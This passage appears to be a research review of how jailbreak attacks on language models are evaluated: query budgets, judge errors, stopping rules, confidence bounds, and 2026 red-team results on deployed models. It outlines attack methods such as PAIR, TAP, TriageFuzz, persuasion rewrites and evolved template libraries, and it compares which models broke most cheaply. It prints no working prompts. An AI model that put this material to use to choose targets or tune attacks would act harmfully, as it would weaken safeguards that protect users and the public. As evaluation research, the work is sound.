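This works only if the target and the surrogate tend to refuse the same prompts. Chen and colleagues compared refusal estimates from several open models and found rank correlations of up to about 0.9, but their test set mixed harmful and harmless prompts, which raises the correlation. If the two groups are equally large, models that agree on which prompts are harmful but rank prompts at random within each group have a correlation of 0.75. A correlation of 0.9 then implies about 0.6 within each group. The within-group correlation is the relevant one for a search because all its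 candidates are harmful.

Even moderate agreement seems useful. The table gives average success rates on six open models for HarmBench requests, counting any success within the budget.

| Queries per request | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | TAP | TriageFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.3% | 36.8% | 42.7% | 63.8% |
| 15 | 28.3% | 48.0% | 52.7% | 76.5% |
| 20 | 32.4% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 86.1% |
| 25 | 34.6% | 61.8% | 63.6% | 92.2% |

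TriageFuzz did slightly better with 10 queries than TAP did with 25. The paper's headline figure of 90% success with over 70% fewer queries matches its result on Gemma-7B, where TriageFuzz needed 18 queries and the best rival needed 62. Chen and colleagues also report an improvement of 20–40% (in percentage points) at 25 queries, but on the two Qwen models the lead over the best rival was smaller, at 18.5 and 11.5 points.

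On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TriageFuzz reached 80.5% with 25 queries, compared with 28% for PAIR. All three commercial targets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, date from 2024 or earlier.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the word-level guidance with random choices of where to make changes, success rose more slowly on all three models. The choice of surrogate made little difference at 25 queries. The attacker model mattered a lot at small budgets. Replacing Vicuna-13B with Gemma 3 12B raised the average success rate at ten queries from 63.8% to 82.5%, a gain almost as large as TriageFuzz's lead over TAP. By 25 queries, the gain was less than two points.

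These differences make it risky to compare figures across papers. With ten queries on Qwen2.5-7B, TAP succeeded 53% of the time in Chen and colleagues' experiment. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, it succeeded 76% of the time with one attacker model and 32% with another. This range is wider than most of the gaps between methods.

The surrogate also can't predict what a separate filter will do. With Llama Guard in front of the six open models, TriageFuzz's average success rate at 25 queries fell from 92.2% to 57.8%.

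### Whether later queries still help

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) ran an evolutionary search with up to 100 queries per request. Each candidate is an invented conversation that ends with the request, which the program sends as a single query. A judge scores each reply from 0 to 5 and gives reasons, and the search stops at a 5. A generator model writes each new candidate using up to two earlier ones, with their scores and the judge's reasons.

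The experiment covered 50 HarmBench requests. It didn't include PAIR or TAP, so it is useful here mainly for showing how success grows with the budget. The first figure in each cell is the share of requests that reached a score of at least 4, and the second is the share that reached 5.

| Target model | 10 queries | 50 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-8B | 100% / 62% | 100% / 88% | 100% / 94% |
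| llama3.1:70B | 96% / 36% | 100% / 68% | 100% / 90% |
| gpt-oss:20B | 76% / 48% | 96% / 78% | 100% / 90% |
| gpt-oss:120B | 40% / 28% | 74% / 46% | 90% / 72% |

A limit of ten queries would have protected gpt-oss:120B on most requests but barely protected the two weakest models. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues report that, on gpt-oss:120B, the share of requests with a score of 5 rose by 18 percentage points between 10 and 50 queries and by 26 between 50 and 100. These figures don't support their conclusion that queries beyond the fiftieth bring limited benefit on the gpt-oss models.

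With repeated sampling, the success rate per query normally falls as the easy requests run out, but in this search it rose. The search reached a score of 5 on 9 of the 36 remaining requests between queries 11 and 50, and on 13 of the remaining 27 between queries 51 and 100. Allowing for the ten extra queries in the second range, the success rate per query nearly doubled.

A search that learns from partial scores could produce this result. But the result comes from 22 requests, the target was also the main judge, and the difference could be due to chance. For scores of at least 4, the rate stayed about level after the first ten queries, which is still better than repeated sampling would usually achieve on requests of unequal difficulty.

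### Making query count part of the objective

Most searches try to maximise success and treat the query budget only as a limit. *Scaling the Strategy Wall* (Tao, Huang and Zheng, 2026) presents CMOOF, which evolves reusable strategy templates to both raise the success rate and reduce the number of queries. It uses NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm for problems with more than one objective. An earlier attack, *BlackDAN* (2024), used the same algorithm to balance success, how easy a prompt is to detect, and its relevance to the request.

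NSGA-II compares templates on each objective separately instead of combining the objectives into one score. Suppose template A succeeds on 90% of requests with an average of 20 queries, B on 70% with 5, and C on 65% with 8. B dominates C because it is better on both counts. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so together they form the Pareto front, the set of options that nothing else beats on every objective. The algorithm selects templates on the front first and, among those, favours the ones that differ most from their neighbours, so it ends with a range of trade-offs.

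A searcher can then pick a template to suit the budget, such as B for an account that might be closed after a few refusals or A for a developer's own tests. Tao and colleagues report a success rate of up to 98.75% on models such as Llama 3, and better query efficiency than earlier methods. However, the most successful template on a Pareto front is usually not the most efficient one, so a single template may not achieve both results.

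Measuring a template's efficiency also takes queries. If the algorithm tests each template on 20 requests and each search takes 10 queries on average, computing one fitness score takes 200 queries.

### Preparation before the first counted query

*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does most of its work before the query count begins. The system revises and combines 47 published jailbreak methods, tests the results on four development models and keeps those that improve. It then freezes the collection and gives it to a coding agent, which attacks new requests with at most ten target queries each.

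On 50 requests, RedDarwin's agent succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. It needed at most four queries per request on GPT-5.6 Sol. On that model and on Claude Sonnet 5, it succeeded more often with its first query alone than TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo or JailbreakSkill did with all ten. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that is a harder goal, since RedDarwin's agent could write a new prompt for every request.

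The agent carried its record of what had worked from one request to the next, so its first query on the fiftieth request could draw on up to 490 earlier queries. JailbreakSkill did the same, but TAP starts again with every request. One of the development models, GPT-5.6 Luna, belongs to the same family as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped.

They tested the value of the collection on 20 requests against Gemini 3.8 Flash, using the same agent each time:

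| Methods available to the agent | ASR at 1 query | ASR at 5 queries | ASR at 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| The 47 original methods | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Original and evolved methods | 45% | 60% | 75% |

The original methods helped only after the agent had seen some replies, while the evolved ones helped from the first query. At ten queries, each row of the table is 25 percentage points, or five requests, higher than the row above. A second agent gained less, rising from 30% with no methods to 50% with all of them, and it did slightly worse on the first query.

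### Costs that a query count leaves out

The table shows roughly how much other work ten target queries involve, based on the published procedures and assuming the search doesn't stop early.

| Method | Preparation | Other model calls per ten target queries |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | None | 10 to write prompts, 10 to judge replies |
| JSB | People write six instructions | 10 to write, 10 to judge |
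| TAP | None | About 20 to write, 20 to check the topic, 10 to judge |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Attacks on 150 practice requests | 10 to write, 10 to judge, plus library searches |
| TriageFuzz | One analysis of the surrogate's internals | 10 to write, 10 to judge, a surrogate run for each prompt, and extra calls to mark the words to change |
| ContextualJailbreak | Up to 35,000 trial queries to choose its rewriting instructions | Up to 10 to write, 10 for a small judge, up to 10 for a large judge |
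| RedDarwin | At least 72 runs, averaging 156 model calls and 6.9 hours | Depends on the agent |

TAP writes about twice as many prompts as it sends. Its first four prompts lead to 16 new versions, of which only six fit within a budget of ten queries. With the same effort, PAIR could send 20 queries, which may be better if queries to the target cost little money and there is no risk of losing an account.

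A search method can use fewer target queries without adding work elsewhere. JSB makes about as many calls as PAIR and succeeds more often. Chen and colleagues say TriageFuzz needs extra local computation, but it may still save computation overall. It did slightly better with 10 queries than PAIR did with 25, and each query it avoids also saves a call to write the prompt and another to judge the reply. A surrogate run takes fairly little computation because the surrogate reads the prompt without writing an answer.

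*Papillon* and *CoP* both count queries only for successful jailbreaks, which leaves out the queries used on failures. A fixed query budget accounts for failures because they lower a method's success rate.

A fixed query budget doesn't account for preparation, which uses by far the most resources in RedDarwin. The 72 runs with complete records made about 11,200 model calls and took about 500 hours, including pauses. Testing each of the 72 candidates once on 50 requests against four development models also takes at least 14,400 queries to those models. Ma and colleagues say their comparison equalises access to the target, not total computation.

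The 11,200 calls average about 75 for each of the 150 searches in the final test, and using the collection on more requests would lower that average. None of the four development models came from Anthropic or Google, so neither company could have noticed the preparation by monitoring queries to its own models.

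## How judges and budgets distort success rates

An attack's measured success rate depends on the judge and the number of attempts as well as on the attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen and colleagues measured the same attack's success rate at 96.0% with one judge and 2.7% with another. Judge errors matter more in a search, because each extra query is another chance for the judge to score a failed attempt as a success.

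### Three judges on the same attacks

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. They used the same 50 AdvBench requests on each model, so every attack has 150 results. One judge was keyword matching, which counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Another was a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. The last was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which followed the StrongREJECT instructions. It gave refusals a score of 0 and rated other replies from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing they were:

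score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

A score above 0.5 counted as a success, so two ratings of 3 were not enough, but a 3 and a 4 were. The table gives averages over the three models for five of the attacks.

| Attack | Replies per request | Keywords | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | up to 9 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
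| Rewriting | up to 25 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 1 | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The low-resource-language attack translates each request into a language that is rare in training data and translates the reply back. It ranked first of eight attacks when success was scored by keyword matching and last when it was scored by the model judge. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such replies as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, even though they don't answer the request.

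The classifier and the model judge also disagreed in both directions, so neither is consistently stricter. DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, gives the cleanest comparison because each judge had only one reply to score. For attacks with several replies, keyword matching counted a success if any reply passed, the model judge used the highest score, and a separate model picked one reply for the classifier to score. Some of the differences in those rows may come from how replies were selected.

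The model judge isn't a reliable reference either. Nobody had checked it against human labels, and its instructions were to give the higher score when unsure. For the persuasion attack on Vicuna, it gave all 50 requests the top score. The judge, Qwen3-30B, had also written the persuasive prompts for that attack.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the study only once, on three small models. With 50 requests, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That makes many of the comparisons on a single model uncertain, but it doesn't explain a 93-point gap between two judges.

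### A ranking that depends on the number of attempts

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists two definitions of attack success rate (ASR) in current use. One averages success over all attempts, while the other counts a request as successful if any attempt succeeds. If 5 of 100 attempts succeed for every request, the average is 5% but the any-attempt rate is 100%.

Even when the definition of success stays the same, changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. In the original test on Vicuna, rewriting had a success rate of 64% and DeepInception 32%, according to the model judge. Rewriting ran five chains of up to five revisions each, while DeepInception got one reply. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed DeepInception five replies and cut rewriting to a single chain. DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%.

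For rewriting, this changed both the number of starting points and the number of replies, so the test can't separate their effects. But the number of chains could explain most of the drop. If all requests were equally difficult and each chain independently succeeded 16% of the time, five chains would succeed 1 − 0.84^5 = 58% of the time, close to the 64% measured. DeepInception was ahead (32% vs. 16%) when it had one reply and rewriting had one chain, and about level (66% vs. 64%) when each had five.

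### Why searching multiplies a judge's errors

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a share *f* of failed replies. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *K* failed attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*, the same formula as for real successes.

| False-positive rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
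| 4% | 34% | 98% | nearly 100% |

A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies would produce an attack success rate (ASR) of 63% after 100 attempts per request, even if no attempt had worked. To keep this false ASR below 5%, the judge could wrongly accept at most about one failed reply in 2,000.

Published judges are far from this standard on difficult replies. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them on two sets of English replies with human labels. The best judge had a false-positive rate of 5.8% on one set and 3.9% on the other. Overall accuracy can hide false positives. Only 73 of the 330 replies in the second set were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right 78% of the time. One judge was right 85.5% of the time on that set, but more than a third of the replies it flagged were not successes.

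These rates probably overstate the errors in a typical search, where most failed replies are plain refusals that a judge easily recognises. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) suggests how low the rate can be. The researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. On the model Olmo-3-7B, their judge flagged at least one reply for 17.9% of the requests. If errors were spread evenly over the requests, a false-positive rate of 2 in 100,000 would alone produce that figure, so the real rate on Olmo's replies can't have been much higher.

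On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one flagged reply rose from 1.6% with one reply per request to 74.0% with 10,000. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged about 1 in 7,400 replies, those errors alone could account for the whole 74.0%. Without checking the flagged replies, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase is real.

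The judge's errors also tend to cluster on particular requests. This slows the growth of false successes as the query budget increases, just as differences in difficulty between requests slow the growth of real ones.

In a smaller test of repeated sampling, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama-2-7B. With one reply per request, ASR was 0% by all three judges. With 100 replies per request, it was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the model judge. Some of the replies were incoherent text containing words from the request. One of the researchers read the replies informally and estimated the rate at about 42%. Repeated sampling therefore exposed a real weakness, but more than half of the successes found by keyword matching were probably false.

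These errors inflate success rates most for attacks that generate many replies. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for more than 6,000 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N initially had the highest ASR of the attacks. It had the lowest after they multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful.

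They also found that four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these replies. The sample left out everything the original judge had rejected, including the easy refusals, so the result doesn't mean that judges are near chance in general. But a search is counted as successful when the judge flags a reply, so accuracy on flagged replies matters more here than accuracy on all replies.

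A search that uses the judge's score as its fitness may evolve towards prompts that the judge wrongly scores as successes. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes a judging method that avoids false positives but misses some real successes, and warns that even this method may be vulnerable to attacks optimised against it.

### What happens when a faulty judge stops the search

Many searches stop at the first reply their judge accepts. If that reply is a false success, the search misses any real successes that later queries would have found. Rescoring the saved replies with a better judge can remove the false success, but it can't recover replies the search never collected.

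Suppose each query has a 2% chance of a real success and a 3% chance of a reply that the judge wrongly accepts. The judge recognises every real success, and each request has a budget of 100 queries.

| How the tester measures success | ASR |
|---|---|
| The faulty judge stops the search and reports the result | 99% |
| The faulty judge stops the search, and a perfect judge scores the final reply | 40% |
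| A perfect judge stops the search and reports the result | 87% |

The 40% is the share of accepted replies that are real. Using it as a corrected figure understates the model's weakness by more than half, so a developer who relied on it would think the model much safer than it is.

A judge that misses real successes makes the search longer. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with human labels on 596 replies. A dedicated classifier found 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three general-purpose models found only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies. If a judge independently has a 65% chance of recognising each real success, the search needs about 1.5 times as many queries to register one, and at 6% it needs about 17 times as many.

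Tan and colleagues recorded searches beyond the usual stopping point, so they could measure the effect of their stopping rule. Lowering JSB's threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 shortened the average search by 2.2 queries but reduced success under the independent judge by 4.6 percentage points.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies per request before stopping. If 30% of flagged replies are actually harmful and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful rises from 30% with one flagged reply to 83% with five. Someone still has to check the replies, and all five will be false positives if the model never answers that request harmfully.

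### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates: conceptual coherence and measurement validity.

Conceptual coherence means that the two success rates estimate comparable quantities. A medical trial would lack it if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Jailbreak studies often make similar comparisons. One reported 89% success for an attack that drew 392 replies per request and 31% for GCG, which got a single reply to its final prompt. Even if each reply had only a 1% chance of succeeding, 392 independent attempts would almost always produce at least one success. A fairer comparison would have scored 392 of the 500 prompts that GCG produced during its search.

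The attack with 392 replies varied the settings that control how a model picks its words, including temperature, which makes replies more random as it rises. Chouldechova and colleagues reran it with 49 replies from each setting. The success rate of a single reply stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 kept rising with temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed, but gave others that had almost never worked a small chance, which adds up over 49 attempts.

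One test of whether complicated attacks beat repeating the request sampled 50 replies to each unchanged request from Llama-2-7B at a temperature of 2.0. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of requests. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study reached 88% on the same model, and most were below 60%. The two studies did not use identical judges, and text at that temperature is often incoherent, which may have caused false successes. Still, an attack that gets 50 attempts needs to be compared with 50 attempts at the plain request, not with one.

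Measurement validity means that the measured rate is close to the quantity it is meant to estimate, which requires the test requests to be harmful. In the earlier study, up to 52% of requests succeeded without an attack, and some were harmless, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that study's category of banned political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two clearly allowed requests.

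The judge also has to be equally accurate on both sides of the comparison. For a single reply,

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR (the true-positive rate) is the share of real successes the judge accepts, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of failures it accepts. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 50%. On one, the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, and on the other 90% and 30%. It is right 80% of the time on both, but reports 46% for one model and 60% for the other.

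Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models by attack success rate. With a rule-based judge, one attack had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

If the error rates are known, a tester can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both models in the example. It works for single replies, but for a search, the tester would need the error rates of the whole process, including the choice of which reply to submit.

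### What zero successes can show

Setting (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance that *n* independent trials all fail, to 5% gives the largest success rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

When no attempts succeed, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the true success rate at roughly three divided by the number of attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AdvBench's 520 prompts and gets a limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174. With 50 requests, the limit is about 6%.

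A clean result is good evidence against common failures but not rare ones. If the true rate is 1%, 520 trials will almost certainly find at least one success. If it is 0.1%, they find none 59% of the time, and a tester would need about 3,000 trials to bring that chance below 5%. Kaur calculates how much a clean result should shift the odds between two possible rates. With 520 trials, it shifts them by a factor of about 14 towards a rate of 0.5% rather than 1%, but only by a factor of 1.3 towards 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

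The calculation depends on what counts as a trial. The queries in an adaptive search aren't independent, so Kaur counts the whole search on a request as one trial. Suppose a tester searches 50 requests with 100 queries each and finds no jailbreak. That is at most 50 trials, so this search would probably break no more than 6% of similar requests within 100 queries. Counting all 5,000 queries as trials would wrongly lower that limit to 0.06%. If the search uses results from earlier requests, or if the requests are close paraphrases, there is even less independent evidence.

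The limit rises further when the judge misses real successes. For 520 single attempts, the limit goes from 0.57% to about 0.9% if the judge detects 65% of real successes, and to nearly 10% if it detects 6%, as the weakest of Gao's judges did.

A failed search is also weak evidence of safety if the search rarely works on anything. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, running the same search on a model known to be vulnerable. If the search breaks vulnerable models 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time, one failure multiplies the odds that a model is safe by nine. If it breaks supposedly safe models 85% of the time, with the rate on vulnerable models unchanged, one failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. A high ASR on vulnerable models therefore doesn't by itself show that a search can distinguish them from safe ones.

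Even a large test that finds no jailbreaks covers only the kinds of requests and search it used. It can't rule out success with a better search or a larger budget.

### What a report needs to state

A report should define success precisely enough for another person to label the replies. Success might mean any reply that isn't a refusal, any policy violation, or an answer that would help someone cause harm. The report should also give the threshold for the judge's score and state whether the attack success rate (ASR) counts replies or requests.

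Researchers should report the query budget per request, including retries, and count calls to the attacker model and judge separately. They should also report how many chains the search ran in parallel. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend testing the unchanged requests with the same number of attempts and settings, to show what the attack adds.

The stopping rule should specify which judge ends the search and what score a reply needs. Where possible, a different judge should score the final results. If the tester saves every prompt and reply in order, others can rescore them later. Running some searches past the first accepted reply shows what stopping early would have missed.

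Evaluators should validate the judge against human labels on replies from the same attacks and target models, and report error rates for each. In a small test, people can check every reply the judge counted as a success, which is at most 50 replies for 50 requests with one submitted reply each. They should also check a sample of the failures to find successes the judge missed.

Finally, the report should give ASR at every budget up to the limit. For repeated sampling, a tester can calculate the whole curve from one set of saved replies. If *H* of *G* replies to a request are harmful, the chance that a random selection of *N* contains at least one is

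1 − C(*G* − *H*, *N*) / C(*G*, *N*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. *Escaping Alignment* uses this method. With 2 harmful replies in 100, the chance of success in 10 attempts is 19%.

For an adaptive search, researchers need to record the query at which each request first broke. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents, plots ASR against budget using the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics, though it measures budget in strategies tried instead of queries. At each step, the method multiplies the share of requests still unbroken by the share of those still being tested that survive the step. Suppose 40 of 50 requests are unbroken when a technical fault ends the search on 10 of them, and the next query breaks 3 of the remaining 30. The unbroken share is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, so the ASR is 28%, whereas counting the 10 interrupted searches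 as failures would give 26%. The method assumes that interruptions are unrelated to difficulty. If a provider closes accounts after repeated refusals, the hardest requests drop out first and the curve rises too fast.

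## What tests of deployed models found

Most experiments on search methods use small open models with no filters in front of them. In 2026, several groups tested the leading companies' own services and found much lower success rates on the best-defended models. On two of Anthropic's models, encodings and templates from earlier research almost never worked, and searches in which an attacker model wrote the prompts succeeded on 5% to 9% of harmful requests. Some other companies' models were far easier to jailbreak, and the estimated price of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold.

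### Four kinds of attack on three Claude models

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 through an API, seeing only their replies. The test set had 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware, misinformation and child safety. With that many requests, a measured rate of 8.5% has a sampling error of about 0.6 percentage points either way.

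Two of the attacks were TAP, a tree search, and PAIR, a rewriting loop. In the third, an attacker model rewrote each request once using human persuasion techniques and got no feedback from the replies. The last was h4rm3l, a set of six fixed alterations, such as encodings and ready-made templates, that a program applies in the same way to every request.

In Franco's settings, PAIR could use up to 96 queries per request, and TAP could use up to 24 if its tree grew from a single prompt. The persuasion attack had one attempt per request, and h4rm3l had six, one for each alteration.

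| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (on part of the test set) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed alterations, per attempt | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The fixed alterations succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5, in 46,956 attempts on each model. Even if every success was on a different request, they worked for only 1.0% of the requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. Human-written templates had already stopped working on GPT-3.5 Turbo by the end of 2023, and these results suggest that Anthropic has blocked the best-known encodings too.

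### Successes at the first step

Just over half of the successful tree searches succeeded at the first of the three steps, with 247 of 477 (52%) on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 (54%) on Fable 5.1. These totals differ from the 393 and 685 successes in Franco's main results, possibly because they come from a different round of scoring, so the shares are approximate.

About half of TAP's successes come at the first step, when it has sent at most three prompts and has not yet used any replies, so they did not depend on feedback. Part of the gap between TAP and h4rm3l must therefore have a cause other than adaptation, which is Franco's explanation. TAP's attacker model writes a prompt to suit each request, while h4rm3l's alterations do not depend on the request's content.

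The next two steps could add up to 21 queries per request but produced only the other half of the successes. Franco concludes that more iterations help the attacker little, and repeated sampling also shows diminishing returns. But a three-level tree can't show what a larger budget would do. On gpt-oss:120B, Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' evolutionary search still broke nearly half of the remaining requests after its fiftieth query.

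### What the judges rejected

During each search, one model scored the replies and determined when to stop. Franco then passed every reply that model had flagged to a panel of five judge models from five companies, and counted a success only if at least four rated the reply harmful. The panel rejected about 85% of the flagged PAIR replies on Opus 4.8 but only 6% of the flagged TAP replies on Fable 5.1.

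Dividing the confirmed successes by the share that survived gives the number of flagged replies, and so the success rate that each search would have had without the panel:

| Attack and target model | Flagged during the search | Confirmed by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Opus 4.8 | 49% | 7.7% |
| PAIR on Fable 5 | 16% | 4.7% |
| TAP on Opus 4.8 | 15.7% | 8.5% |
| TAP on Fable 5 | 8.4% | 5.0% |
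| TAP on Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 8.8% |

With a single judge, PAIR would have appeared to jailbreak Opus 4.8 on half of the requests. PAIR also had the largest query budget, which gave the scorer the most chances to count a failed reply as a success.

The panel can't restart a search that the scorer stopped too soon. On Fable 5, about 260 tree searches ended on a reply that the panel then rejected. If all of these searches had gone on to succeed, the rate on Fable 5 would have been 8.4%, close to the rate on Fable 5.1. Successes that the scorer missed also never reached the panel, so the true rates are probably higher than the confirmed ones.

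One of the five judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated 20% of the flagged replies harmful, while the other four each rated between 58% and 67% harmful. A confirmed success therefore usually needed votes from all four other judges.

The number of votes required also affects the ranking of the models. With TAP and persuasion combined, the success rate was 8.2% on Fable 5.1, 5.8% on Opus 4.8 and 2.7% on Fable 5. If one or two votes had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have been the least robust. Fable 5 was the most robust under every voting rule.

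### Whether Fable 5.1 is weaker than Fable 5

The persuasion attack worked on 0.4% of requests on Fable 5 and 7.6% on Fable 5.1, an 18-fold increase. But Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two, and used a version of Qwen3.8-27B as the attacker model instead of a version of Qwen3-32B. Both were open models altered so that they wouldn't refuse. The model that scored TAP's replies during the search also changed.

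Franco argues that a stronger attacker model should have helped every attack about equally, whereas persuasion improved far more than tree search. Chen and colleagues' results with TriageFuzz suggest that the benefit depends on the query budget, since a better attacker model helped far more at ten queries than at 25. A search can make up for weak prompts by sending more of them, but an attack with one attempt can't. The new attacker model could therefore have helped persuasion most, which is the attack where Fable 5.1 looks worst.

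Franco's other argument is stronger. On child-safety requests, the success rate of tree search fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, and a better attacker model is very unlikely to have caused that drop. Robustness seems to have improved in at least this area, even if it fell in others. Franco has not run the new attacker model against Fable 5, which would show how much of the 18-fold increase came from the change in target model rather than the change in attacker.

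Fable 5 gave an empty reply to 44% of the TAP and persuasion attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. The next table excludes attempts that got an empty reply.

| Success rate among attempts that got a reply | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Under tree search, Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 nearly disappears when only attempts that got a reply are counted, so most of the advantage seems to come from prompts that got no answer. Empty replies still offer protection, since an attacker gains nothing from them. The comparison is rough, because the prompts Fable 5 answered may have been milder than the ones it didn't. Under persuasion, large differences remain even among attempts that got a reply.

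### The price of a universal jailbreak

In FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues look for jailbreaks that keep working across many requests. Someone who wants help with a weapon will have many questions, so an attack that works on one request in twenty is of limited use. They call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in any one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

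The attacks are combinations of known techniques, fixed in advance and not adapted to the model's replies. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500.

| Target model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
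| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |

The $58 and $278 are the amount spent on testing each model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5, that works out to about $3,650 for 63 jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker who screens candidates and stops at the first success would spend $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Neither range includes biology, where the random attacks produced no universal jailbreak on any of the four models.

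The two methods give different results for where Grok is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, reports an average cost of $24 per jailbreak for cyberattacks, the lowest of any domain. But for an attacker who stops at the first success, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-copies, which lower the average cost per jailbreak but do less to help an attacker find the first one.

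The announcement also says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested. FAR.AI's technical report contradicts this. It lists no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5, and most of the attacks found at random worked in only one domain.

The reported number of universal jailbreaks is probably too low. A reply counted as a success only if three automated scorers agreed. People who checked 600 replies found that the scorers had accepted 2.3% of the failures and rejected 23.6% of the real successes. Among the checked replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Grok 4.3, about 28% of those rejected were real successes. At that rate, an attack that failed the test with a measured success rate of 70% would actually have worked on about 76% of requests.

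Fixed attacks still work on some 2026 models. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have patched their models against the exact wording of public prompts, so they expressed the ideas behind those prompts in new words and combined several at a time. The resulting prompts worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but produced no universal jailbreak on Opus 4.8, where Franco's fixed alterations also failed almost every time. Even without any attack, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of 180 technical requests, each sent ten times.

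### How finding nothing gives a lower bound

If none of *n* candidates works, the rule of three puts the largest plausible share of working candidates at about 3/*n*. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then have to try at least *n*/3 candidates on average, and

expected cost ≥ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × *n*/3

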